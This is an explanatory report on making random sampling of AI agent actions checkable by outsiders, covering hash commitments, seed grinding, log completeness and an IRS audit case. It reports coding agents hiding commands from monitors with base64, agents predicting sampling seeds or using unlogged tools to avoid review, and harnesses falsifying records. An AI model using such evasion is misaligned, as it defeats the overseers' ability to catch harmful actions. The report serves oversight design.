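# Verifiable random sampling of AI agent actions for oversight review

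## Partial review of AI agents and the tools for checking it

Verifiable random sampling selects an AI agent's actions for review at random, in a way that an outside party can check afterwards. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other software, often for hours with no person watching. At a large company, agents take far more actions than people can review, and sometimes more than the company wants to pay a second AI model to review. Reviewers therefore examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, which only works if nobody steered the selection.

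An action, in what follows, means one recorded step of an agent, such as a tool call, a message sent or a file changed. The review rate is the share of actions selected for review. Four parties matter:

- The agent takes the actions.
- The operator is the organisation that runs the agent. It also controls the monitor's inputs, computing budget and settings.
- The monitor is the AI model or human team that reviews some of the actions.
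- The external principal is a party outside the operator, such as a regulator, a customer or an independent auditor, to whom the monitor also answers.

The external principal wants to hear about all harmful actions. The operator partly shares that interest, since its agents might delete the company's own work. But review costs money, and a finding can delay a release or end up in court. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted the breach among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An operator in that position has a reason to prefer a report that shows no problems, even if it is incomplete.

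Agents can work against review as well. OpenAI has reported that some of its internal coding agents got commands past monitors by encoding them in base64, which turns text into unreadable strings of letters and digits. The company attributes most such behaviour to an excessive drive to finish the task and has not seen evidence of longer-term scheming. For sampling, the motive matters less than the fact that an agent may try to influence what the reviewer sees.

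The monitor answers to two parties but depends on one of them for all its funding. When the monitor is an outside firm, this dependence is commercial. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with their makers, though it otherwise takes no payment from them. These pressures can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. Proof is useful to an honest operator too, because without it readers can't tell an honest clean report from a rigged one.

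### Where review is already partial

Most public information is about offline monitoring, in which an AI model reads transcripts of agents' work afterwards and passes suspicious ones to people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports only two companies known to have published anything about their offline monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies divide the work quite differently.

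OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor gets the full context of each run, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and the more severe cases go to people within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1%, comes mainly from custom or local setups.

At that level of coverage, the machine stage checks almost everything, and people then read only the cases the monitor ranked as severe. If the monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour, or a model declines to report on a copy of itself, the ranking will not bring the case to a human reviewer. OpenAI's published evidence that its monitor works is that it flagged everything employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this tells outsiders little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

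Anthropic does sample, and it has published the rates. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's 186-page document, gives them by type of traffic. (A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by handing it tools and feeding back the results; a completion is the model's output.)

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
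|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | 100% |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

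A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week for Anthropic's researchers to read by hand.

The low monitoring rates mattered in practice. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with some safeguards removed and internet access deliberately enabled. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet, and 17 of the 19 such actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the same commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic it monitored at a rate of 0.2%, or one record in 500.

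Model tests were also thinly monitored. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts, after the fact. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes one consequence: an incident in April 2026 went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's eventual full review flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer reading and did not find an incident from January until August. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the rates in the table may already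 be out of date.

These figures cover how much each company reviews, but no laboratory appears to have published how it selects the transcripts. Anthropic's rates come closest, but a rate of 0.2% could come from a fair random draw or from a filter that happens to pass one record in 500. To tell which, an outsider would want to know what produces the random numbers, who can rerun the draw and whether anyone could repeat it with the same result. Outside critics have mostly not asked about selection either. GovAI's five recommendations include reporting the fraction of outputs monitored and the delay before an attack is discovered, but none concerns the selection method.

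Developers have a good reason to keep gaps in their monitoring private, because an agent that knows which traffic is unwatched could misbehave there. Anthropic left certain weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its report partly to keep them out of training data. This concern applies much less to publishing a random selection rule. If every action has the same 2% chance of review and the random numbers are generated after the action, knowing the rule does not help an agent find one that will escape review.

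Developers now use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe this wider problem in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, and they include methods for verifying such oversight among those priorities.

### Outside assessors in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both.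 The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. By the new year, six of the most important operators should therefore each have something like an external principal, or at least someone working on behalf of one. The company will mostly decide what that person can see.

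OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements grant less than he promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story produced by NPR, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and assessors can publish only after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied to NPR that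 no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, quotes the detailed terms, and some of them are better than the headlines suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. METR's assignment covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that assignment and gets the run's monitoring records. Transluce, by contrast, cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

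Earlier assessments had similar limits. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report relied partly on unredacted sample data that Anthropic supplied. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted.

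None of this is evidence that a company gave an assessor a flattering sample. Some of the restrictions protect customers' data or trade secrets, and would be familiar to auditors in any industry. But an assessor who receives 400 transcripts from the operator cannot tell whether the selection is fair or curated, even if the staff are candid. Wider access helps only so far, because there is too much to read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents whose judgment they considered worse than their own. An assessor with full access would still read only a sample, but could draw it independently if it trusted the list it was drawing from.

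### A day of 20,000 actions

As a running example, suppose an operator's agents take 20,000 actions in a day. The review rate is 2%, so the monitor examines 400 of them. No one knows it, but 20 of the 20,000 actions are harmful.

Suppose the draw is honest and the monitor recognises any harmful action it examines. Each of the 20 harmful actions has a 98% chance of not being drawn, so the chance that none is drawn is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The monitor therefore has about a 33% chance of catching at least one.

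If the operator picks the 400 actions and knows which 20 are harmful, it can leave those out, and the probability of catching one falls to zero. It can also do this with only a suspicion that trouble would come from one project, whose agents took 1,000 of the day's actions. It quietly drops that project and draws 400 at random from the other 19,000. If all 20 harmful actions belong to the project, the chance of catching one is again zero, and the sample will pass any statistical test of randomness that an outsider runs on the 19,000.

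The rigged draw produces a clean report every day, but the honest draw also produces one on two days out of three, so an external principal who receives a single clean report can hardly tell which kind of draw it came from. Evidence that the draw was honest has to come from how the operator made the selection.

High coverage does not remove the problem either. At OpenAI's figure of 99.9%, a day of 20,000 actions would leave 20 unmonitored. Those 20 could include every harmful action in the example if someone can arrange for the harmful actions to go unmonitored.

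### The cryptographic tools

Six standard tools make a selection checkable. All of them are decades old and come with ordinary software libraries.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a fingerprint in microseconds. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, and the best known general method would take about 2^128 attempts. Nobody knows how to recover an input from its fingerprint either, except by guessing inputs and hashing them.

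Guessing is a real weakness when the input is predictable. If a log entry can only read "approved" or "refused", an outsider who holds its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. A *salted commitment* closes this hole. The operator picks a long random value r, the salt, joins it to the entry m, and publishes

c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. The value c is the commitment. Without r, nobody can test guesses about m, so the entry stays secret. The operator cannot change its mind either, because a different entry with the same c would mean two inputs with one hash. To reveal the entry later, the operator hands over r and m together, which is the *opening*, and the external principal recomputes c. In the example the operator can commit to all 20,000 actions in the evening and open only the 400 selected ones. The other 19,600, with whatever customer data they contain, stay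 private.

A *Merkle tree* condenses the day's 20,000 commitments into one, which is easier to publish. With four commitments, c1 to c4, the operator hashes them in pairs to get H(c1, c2) and H(c3, c4), then hashes those two results together to get the root. Changing any of the four commitments changes the root. To prove that c3 belongs under the root, the operator supplies c4 and H(c1, c2). The external principal hashes c3 with c4, hashes the result with H(c1, c2), and compares the final value with the published root. Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so with 20,000 actions a proof takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, and all 400 proofs together take less than 200 kilobytes. The proofs show that the opened actions were in the list, but hashing cannot establish that the list was complete or that it described the actions truthfully.

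A log grows all day, and rebuilding a tree at every step is unnecessary if each entry can carry the hash of everything before it. That arrangement is a *hash chain*:

h1 = H(a1), h2 = H(h1, a2), h3 = H(h2, a3), and so on,

where a1, a2 and a3 are the successive entries. Suppose the external principal receives the value h9000 at noon. If the operator edits action 5 in the afternoon, every later link changes, and the recomputed h9000 no longer matches. The protection depends on someone outside holding a link. An operator that has kept the whole chain to itself can alter action 5 and recompute everything after it in well under a second, and the new chain will look perfectly consistent. A chain is also a slow way to prove one entry, because the checker has to walk through all the links between that entry and the value it holds. So a system might well use a chain while the day runs and a tree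 once the list has closed.

A *digital signature* shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. The signer holds a private key, which is needed to produce a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The operator might sign "root for 3 December, 20,000 actions" together with the root itself. If the operator later shows a customer one root for that day and a regulator another, the customer and regulator can compare them, and the two signatures prove that the operator issued both.

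The last tool, a *pseudorandom generator*, makes the selection. It is a fixed procedure that stretches a short starting value, the *seed*, into a long series of numbers that look random. For example, a toy generator might multiply the seed by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 gives 6, and repeating the step gives 1, then 8, then 11. Anyone who uses the same seed gets the same series. The toy is useless for security because anyone who sees one number can work out the next. A cryptographic generator produces a series that, as far as anyone knows, nobody without the seed can predict or distinguish from real randomness.

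One simple construction computes the hash H(seed, i) for each action number i from 1 to 20,000, treats each hash as a number, and selects the 400 actions with the lowest hash values. An external principal who has the seed can repeat this on a laptop and get the same 400. If the operator presents action 4,817 for review and the computation did not select it, the principal can see the mismatch immediately.

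Repeating the computation confirms that the 400 actions follow from the seed, but not that the seed was chosen fairly. An operator that chooses its own seed can privately try one after another and keep the first whose 400 actions contain nothing embarrassing. Cryptographers call this kind of redrawing "grinding". The published values would all still check out, even though the operator had hand-picked the sample.

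## What shows that a sample was not hand-picked

An operator that tries seeds in private until one suits it still ends up with 400 actions that a generator really produced. Whether that sample deserves the name "random" depends on what the word means. Discussions of audits tend to run together four different things:

- A *representative* sample resembles the whole in the respects that matter.
- A *random* sample comes from a draw in which every item had a known chance and nothing except chance decided.
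- A sample that its drawer *calls random* comes with a statement to that effect.
- A *checkably random* sample comes with evidence from which other people can confirm how the draw went.

A representative sample can still be hand-picked. In the running example, the operator could pick 400 actions with exactly the same mix of teams, tools and hours as the day's 20,000, and leave out all 20 harmful ones. A random sample, meanwhile, may not be representative. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draws tax returns at random for its research audits but gives high earners a far greater chance of selection. Anyone who wants to describe taxpayers in general has to weight the results, which is possible as long as the chances of selection are known.

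### What the sample itself can reveal

Suppose an external principal has the 400 actions but no information about where they came from. An honest draw makes every possible set of 400 equally likely, so a particular set with nothing harmful in it is as likely as a particular set full of incidents. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Accountable Algorithms* that any outcome a random process could have produced is consistent, on its face, with that process. Their example is a winning lottery ticket numbered 1 2 3 4 5, which looks rigged but is as likely as any other.

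A clean sample gives a little evidence about whether the operator hand-picked it. Suppose the principal knows that 20 of the day's 20,000 actions were harmful. An honest draw would come out clean 67% of the time, and a draw from only the 19,980 harmless actions would always come out clean, so a clean report multiplies the odds of rigging by 1.5. Thirty clean days in a row would multiply them by about 180,000, but only if there were 20 harmful actions every day. For a principal who doesn't know this, another good explanation for thirty clean reports is that the agents did nothing wrong.

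Statistical tests can catch clumsy rigging. If the operator leaves out a project whose agents took 1,000 of the 20,000 actions, a principal who knows the project's size will notice, because an honest draw includes about 20 of its actions on average and misses it entirely about once in a billion draws. The principal needs a trustworthy list of all the actions, as well as the sample, to run this test. The operator can still evade it by redrawing until the sample contains none of the actions it wants to hide. This takes only 1.5 attempts on average, because two in three honest draws contain none of them. Kroll and colleagues point out that a tumbler of numbered balls yields only a few results an hour, while a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

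Publishing the sampling software does not show that a sample was not hand-picked either. A program that draws fresh random numbers selects a different sample on each run, so reviewers cannot tell from its code whether it produced the sample they were given, or how many other samples the operator discarded.

### Two tax audits

In November 2019, the IRS began an unusually intensive audit of James Comey, the FBI director President Trump had fired two years earlier. In October 2021, it began the same kind of audit of Andrew McCabe, Comey's former deputy and another frequent target of Trump's attacks. The IRS told both men by letter that it had selected their returns at random. Neither knew about the other's audit until a reporter told them.

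The figures in The New York Times' *Comey and McCabe, two Trump foes, both faced intensive IRS audits* (2022) put the odds of selection at about 1 in 30,600 for Comey's 2017 return and 1 in 19,250 for McCabe's 2019 return. Multiplying them gives 1 in 589 million, which greatly overstates how unlikely the coincidence was, for two reasons. First, nobody had named these two men in advance, and Trump had many enemies, so the chance that some of them would be selected was much larger. Second, the odds varied between taxpayers. According to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the chance of selection for 2017 ranged from 1 in 58,692 in the least exposed group of returns to 1 in 138 in the most exposed. Outsiders did not know which groups the two men were in, but if both were in the most exposed groups for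 their years, the combined figure would be about 1 in 28,000.

So the odds could not settle the matter, and neither could the IRS, because it closely guarded its selection process and the law barred it from discussing individual cases. It could say that software made the selection and that its commissioner had no part in it, but it offered no evidence. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee said it was alarming that someone around Trump might have requested the audits. In Harvard Law School's *The odds are long but not impossible*, Keith Fogg, a tax lawyer who had worked for the IRS's chief counsel, thought tampering unlikely but could not rule out that someone with access to the system had arranged it.

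The inspector general's staff then examined the question from July to October 2022, with access that no outsider had. They found that, for the original draw, IRS researchers gave a contractor a seed before the tax season opened, and the contractor used it to generate 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each week's returns were sorted by taxpayer number, and each return received a random number. The program selected a return if its number was no higher than the rate for its group. With a rate of 0.0072, for example, a return that received 0.00085 was selected.

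In 2022 a different contractor reran the original programs with the original seeds, for the weeks up to April 2018 and July 2020, and got the same returns. TIGTA compared the files itself and found no code that would force a particular person into the sample. It concluded that the original selection was random. However, the IRS had not kept the random number file, and TIGTA did not test about 770 returns on a new form for older taxpayers, which the IRS had selected separately. The main result still seems solid because the original contractor had the seed before the returns came in.

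But the IRS later ran short of auditors and cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 returns to 4,000, in two steps, and the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000. Its researchers used new seeds for the cuts and did not record them beforehand. TIGTA watched an official rerun the cuts with the seeds the researchers named afterward, and the rerun selected the same returns. This confirmed that the final samples followed from those seeds, but not why the researchers had used those seeds rather than others. The cuts kept about 35% of the 2017 returns. If each return had the same chance of being kept, someone who wanted to keep a particular one would have needed only about three tries with different seeds.

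TIGTA found no misconduct, but said there was a risk that officials had chosen seeds that kept specific taxpayers in the sample. IRS officials conceded that they could choose seeds "in a more public fashion", such as in front of outside witnesses. Eric Toder, formerly a senior tax economist at the Treasury, told The Hill (*Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*) that nobody could definitively rule out steering at that stage, but that he was 99.99% sure there had been none. He is probably right. TIGTA promised to check further how officials had picked the seeds. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) repeats the finding but gives no result from that check, and TIGTA does not appear to have published one since.

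The same IRS research office was responsible for the seeds in both draws. An inspector could clear only one of the draws, because somebody had recorded its seed at the right time. Investigators cannot make up for a missing record later, however much access they have.

Brazil's supreme court has a similar problem. It assigns cases to judges by a computerised draw and has refused requests for details of the software. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) argue that this secrecy leaves the court unable to dispel even unjustified suspicion.

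### Rescorla's remedy

The security engineer Eric Rescorla responded to the Times story with a design for a draw that outsiders could check, in Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*. In outline, the IRS would publish three things before anyone knew the seed:

1. the list of taxpayers, in a fixed order;
2. the algorithm that turns a seed into a selection from that list;
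3. the method for producing the seed, which outsiders must be able to verify and which nobody with a motive to cheat may predict or control.

Once the seed exists, anyone can run the algorithm and get the same names. Someone who knows the seed can also rearrange the list or adjust the algorithm to get a preferred result, so both must be fixed before the seed is known. Rescorla would not allow even honest corrections after that point, because a person who had spotted an error could wait for the outcome and then decide whether to mention it.

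Publishing a list of taxpayers would seriously violate their privacy, so the design replaces the names with coded values from a verifiable random function (a keyed function whose outputs come with proofs that they are correct). Several organisations would create the seed by each committing to a random contribution and then revealing it. The combined seed is random if at least one of them chose its contribution at random and kept it secret until the others had committed.

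Rescorla warns that nobody has analysed the design, and he names two weaknesses. The IRS could protect a friend by leaving him off the list, and the coded values would hide the omission. It could also select him properly and then not carry out the audit. These weaknesses may be tolerable for tax audits, where the worry was that the IRS had singled people out, but they are much more serious for AI agents, because the operator is tempted to leave actions out. A taxpayer who gets an audit letter has every reason to ask how the IRS chose him, but nobody complains when an agent's action is never drawn.

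### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues have a name for what the IRS could not demonstrate. *Procedural regularity* means that the decision-maker announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. They trace the idea to the legal principle of due process and apply it to automated decisions, including the lottery in which the US State Department allocates some immigration visas. They want computer systems to give four assurances:

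- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Any random inputs were beyond the control of interested parties.

They add that a random choice has to bind whoever runs the system, because otherwise the operator can repeat it until it gives the result they want. The IRS's cut from 11,581 returns to 4,000 was reproducible, but the people making the cut controlled the random input.

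A decision-maker can demonstrate procedural regularity while keeping its rule secret, by committing to the rule and later proving that it followed it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is limited, since a bad rule applied consistently is still a bad rule. If an operator made a fair, procedurally regular draw from a log that omits half of what its AI agents did, and gave the sample to a monitor that can't recognise sabotage, the principal would learn very little about the agents.

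### The argument in six premises

To get from a clean sample to a conclusion about the actions that nobody reviewed, an external principal needs all of the following:

1. The list holds every action in scope.
2. No interested party could predict or steer the seed.
3. The operator fixed one list before the seed existed, and one draw counted.
4. The sample is what the announced rule yields from that list and that seed.
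5. The monitor reviewed every selected action, or the action counts as a failure.
6. The review has a known sensitivity, which is the probability that it recognises a harmful action when it sees one.

Therefore the number of harmful actions among the unreviewed ones is below a certain bound, with a stated level of confidence.

Suppose all six hold, the sensitivity is 100% and the 400 sampled actions are clean. The principal can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 150 of the day's 20,000 actions were harmful, because if 150 or more were, an honest draw would include at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

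Each premise can fail while the other five hold:

| Premise | A case in which it alone fails | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete list | An agent sends 50 commands through a tool that writes no log. | The agent, or an operator that prefers not to know |
| 2. Seed beyond prediction and steering | The seed is a hash of the date, so an agent works out in the morning which action numbers will escape. | The agent by predicting, the operator by steering |
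| 3. One list, one draw | The draw hits a harmful action, so the operator reports a technical fault and uses the next day's seed. | The operator |
| 4. Sample follows the rule | The rule selects action 12,040 and the operator hands over 12,041. | The operator, or a reviewer with a grudge |
| 5. Every selected action accounted for | Three selected records are "corrupted", and the report presents the other 397 as the whole sample. | The operator, or a reviewer short of time |
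| 6. Known sensitivity | The monitor misses nine harmful actions in ten, and the report assumes that it misses none. | The agent, or an operator that paid for a cheap monitor |

The risk from the agent is mainly that it will *predict* the selection. If it knows that action 7,000 will go unreviewed, it can arrange for its harmful step to be action 7,000, without any control over the draw. The operator has the access to *steer* the selection, and that is the main risk on its side. An outside reviewer usually has less to hide, but someone may accuse it of targeting. If one team's agents account for most of the findings in a quarter, that team's manager may well suspect, as Comey did, that the selection was not random. A reviewer who can prove that the draw was fair can fully answer that suspicion.

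These interests affect whether the list or the seed should be fixed first. The IRS fixed its seed before collecting the returns, which protected the original draw well enough because taxpayers could not find out the seed or adapt their returns to it. An AI agent that got hold of a seed could adapt its behaviour within minutes, so the third premise puts the list before the seed. The reverse order can work only if the seed stays secret from everyone who can influence the list.

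Some failed premises are easier to correct for than others. If three selected records are missing, the principal can count all three as harmful and recalculate the bound. If the monitor is known to miss half of the harmful actions it reviews, the bound roughly doubles and remains useful. If a second record contains 100 actions that the log omitted, the principal can add 100 to the bound. A steered seed is harder to correct for because the correction depends on how many seeds the operator tried in private, which the principal cannot see. If the operator tried a million seeds and kept one that gave a clean sample, the bound of 150 in the example would have to rise to about 800.

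### Reviewing only the riskiest actions

Many people who run a monitor would object to random sampling because it uses up reviews on harmless file edits. They would rather have software rank all 20,000 actions by suspicion and send the top 400 to the monitor. OpenAI's human reviewers work in much this way, reading the cases that a model has ranked as severe.

Reviewing the top-ranked actions is often a far better way to catch harmful ones than reviewing a random sample. If the ranking puts 15 of the 20 harmful actions in the top 400, the monitor has a chance to catch 15, while a random draw of 400 would include an average of 0.4. The procedure can also be regular in the sense of Kroll and colleagues, because the operator can commit to the log and the ranking software in advance, and an outsider can then rerun the ranking to confirm that the monitor received the right 400.

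The conclusion about the unreviewed actions still does not follow. The monitor has reviewed the 400 actions that the software scored as most suspicious, and the 19,600 others differ from them in exactly that respect. If the software gives low scores to some kind of bad action, actions of that kind go unreviewed, and clean results from the top 400 do not show how many there are. An agent that can estimate its own score can also predict the selection and avoid it by staying below the cut-off. Auditors call a sample chosen for such reasons *judgmental*, and TIGTA notes that nobody can project results from one to the whole population. TIGTA itself used judgmental samples when it checked, on just 20 returns, that the IRS programs sorted returns into the right groups, so that part of its inquiry supports a weaker conclusion than the rerun of the draw does. An operator can review the highest-risk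 actions and also draw a random sample, provided that it keeps the two sets of results separate.

### An honest operator with a poor generator

Suppose the operator doesn't want to steer the sample, but its engineers wrote the sampling program in a hurry. Every night the program uses the time in whole seconds as its seed and selects 400 action numbers. The samples look random and pass the usual tests.

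An agent that knows the program runs within a particular minute has only 60 possible seeds to consider, so it can compute all 60 samples in advance. Each sample has a 98% chance of leaving out a given action number, so the chance that all 60 leave it out is 0.98^60, or about 30%. Roughly 6,000 of the 20,000 action numbers will therefore not be sampled, whichever second the program starts. The second premise fails even though everyone at the company acted in good faith. The operator could truthfully promise that it did not interfere, but that would not make the premise hold.

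Honest mistakes can also break the fourth premise, as one did at the IRS. The plan called for a new random number for each return, but a programming error made the software repeatedly go back to an earlier place in the file and reuse the same numbers. TIGTA still considered the selection random, but some of the returns selected were not the ones the plan would have selected. Reusing numbers may also make selections in different weeks correlated, in which case the sample would contain less independent information than its size suggests.

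The error dated from 2010, and nobody noticed it until the contractor worked through the code in 2022. Rerunning the program could not have exposed it, because the same faulty code gives the same output each time. An external principal who wants to check the fourth premise should therefore use the published rule to write a separate program and compare its selection with the operator's.

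## Whether the log contains every action

A draw cannot select an action that is missing from the list, even if nobody could influence the seed and the operator followed its selection rule exactly. The external principal therefore needs a reason to believe the first premise, that the list contains every action in scope.

Financial auditors have long had the same problem. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents, rather than from the recorded sales. The auditor should then look for a recorded sale that matches each shipment.

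### Integrity and completeness

A log has *integrity* if nobody has edited, deleted or reordered its entries since the system wrote them. It is *complete* if every action in scope has an entry. Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures protect integrity well. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that numbers each agent action, chains the entries together and regularly publishes a root on a public blockchain. In the paper's tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different logs to different people, with no false alarms. At the paper's figures of 512 bytes per action and $2.30 per 100,000 actions, the running example's 20,000 actions would take up about 10 megabytes and cost 46 cents a day to publish.

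The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state outright that completeness is not one of its goals. If action 5 is never recorded, the next action gets the number 5, and the chain shows no sign of the omission.

### Two days with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no inspection of such a log can by itself establish that nothing is missing. The proof assumes that the audited party, which is an agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out actions, but it never records an action it did not take. There may also be independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, whose records are accurate and which the audited party cannot tamper with.

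A checking rule uses some of these records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao and colleagues call a rule *sound* if every claim it classifies as supported is true and every claim it classifies as contradicted is false.

The central lemma states that if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. Because the rule uses only the records, it gives the same answer for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so "undecidable" is the only sound answer.

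The log alone cannot show that it contains every action of the day. Suppose the agents take 20,000 actions and the log lists them all. If they had instead taken 20,050 and the extra 50 never reached the log, the entries would be identical, and so would the Merkle root, the operator's signature and any link of the chain that an outsider holds. The same seed would select the same 400 actions, and the monitor would write the same report. According to one of the paper's corollaries, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot support the claim that the log is complete if that party could have left out an offending action without changing any independent record.

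Accepting 95% confidence instead of requiring a sound rule, which is never wrong, would not solve the problem. The two histories produce identical data, so no statistic computed from the log can favour one over the other. The principal would be relying on a prior opinion about how often operators like this one lose entries. The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but dropping it only adds possible histories, so the impossibility remains.

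Zhao and colleagues illustrate a solution with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The researchers narrow this to the checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission that a person had approved beforehand and that named the recipient and the file. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records the permissions, and a mail gateway logs everything that leaves the firm.

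The agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but it lists only three such emails, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. But the auditor now knows to ask about the fourth email, which no random draw from the agent's log could have selected.

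Contradicting the firm's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email that the agent sent without a permission contradicts the claim, provided that the record of permissions is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would include any such email, and has to match every delivery in March to a permission.

### What real records are worth

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested records from working harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs an agent's tool calls, and it usually also writes the only record of what the agent did.

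One audit began by checking whether any of sixteen agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that ran the agent. None does. Three keep an append-only log, but the software that runs the agent also writes the log. The other thirteen keep nothing similar. An AI model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company also found that none passed. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but this one rests only on the two models' judgments.

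The team then added a hash chain to the coding tool aider and made aider falsify its own record. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This result was certain in advance, because aider computed each hash from the false record it had just written.

Harnesses also lose log entries without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the gaps probably did little harm, but nothing in the records showed that entries were missing.

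Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can notice a doctored record. They copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one passage in each copy. They refined the changes until a strong AI model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Then they gave originals and copies separately to three AI models and 20 human annotators. The last row of the table comes from later runs, in which the team compared each record with a second one.

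| Method of checking | Altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Reading by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Reading by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Reading by people, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second record | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

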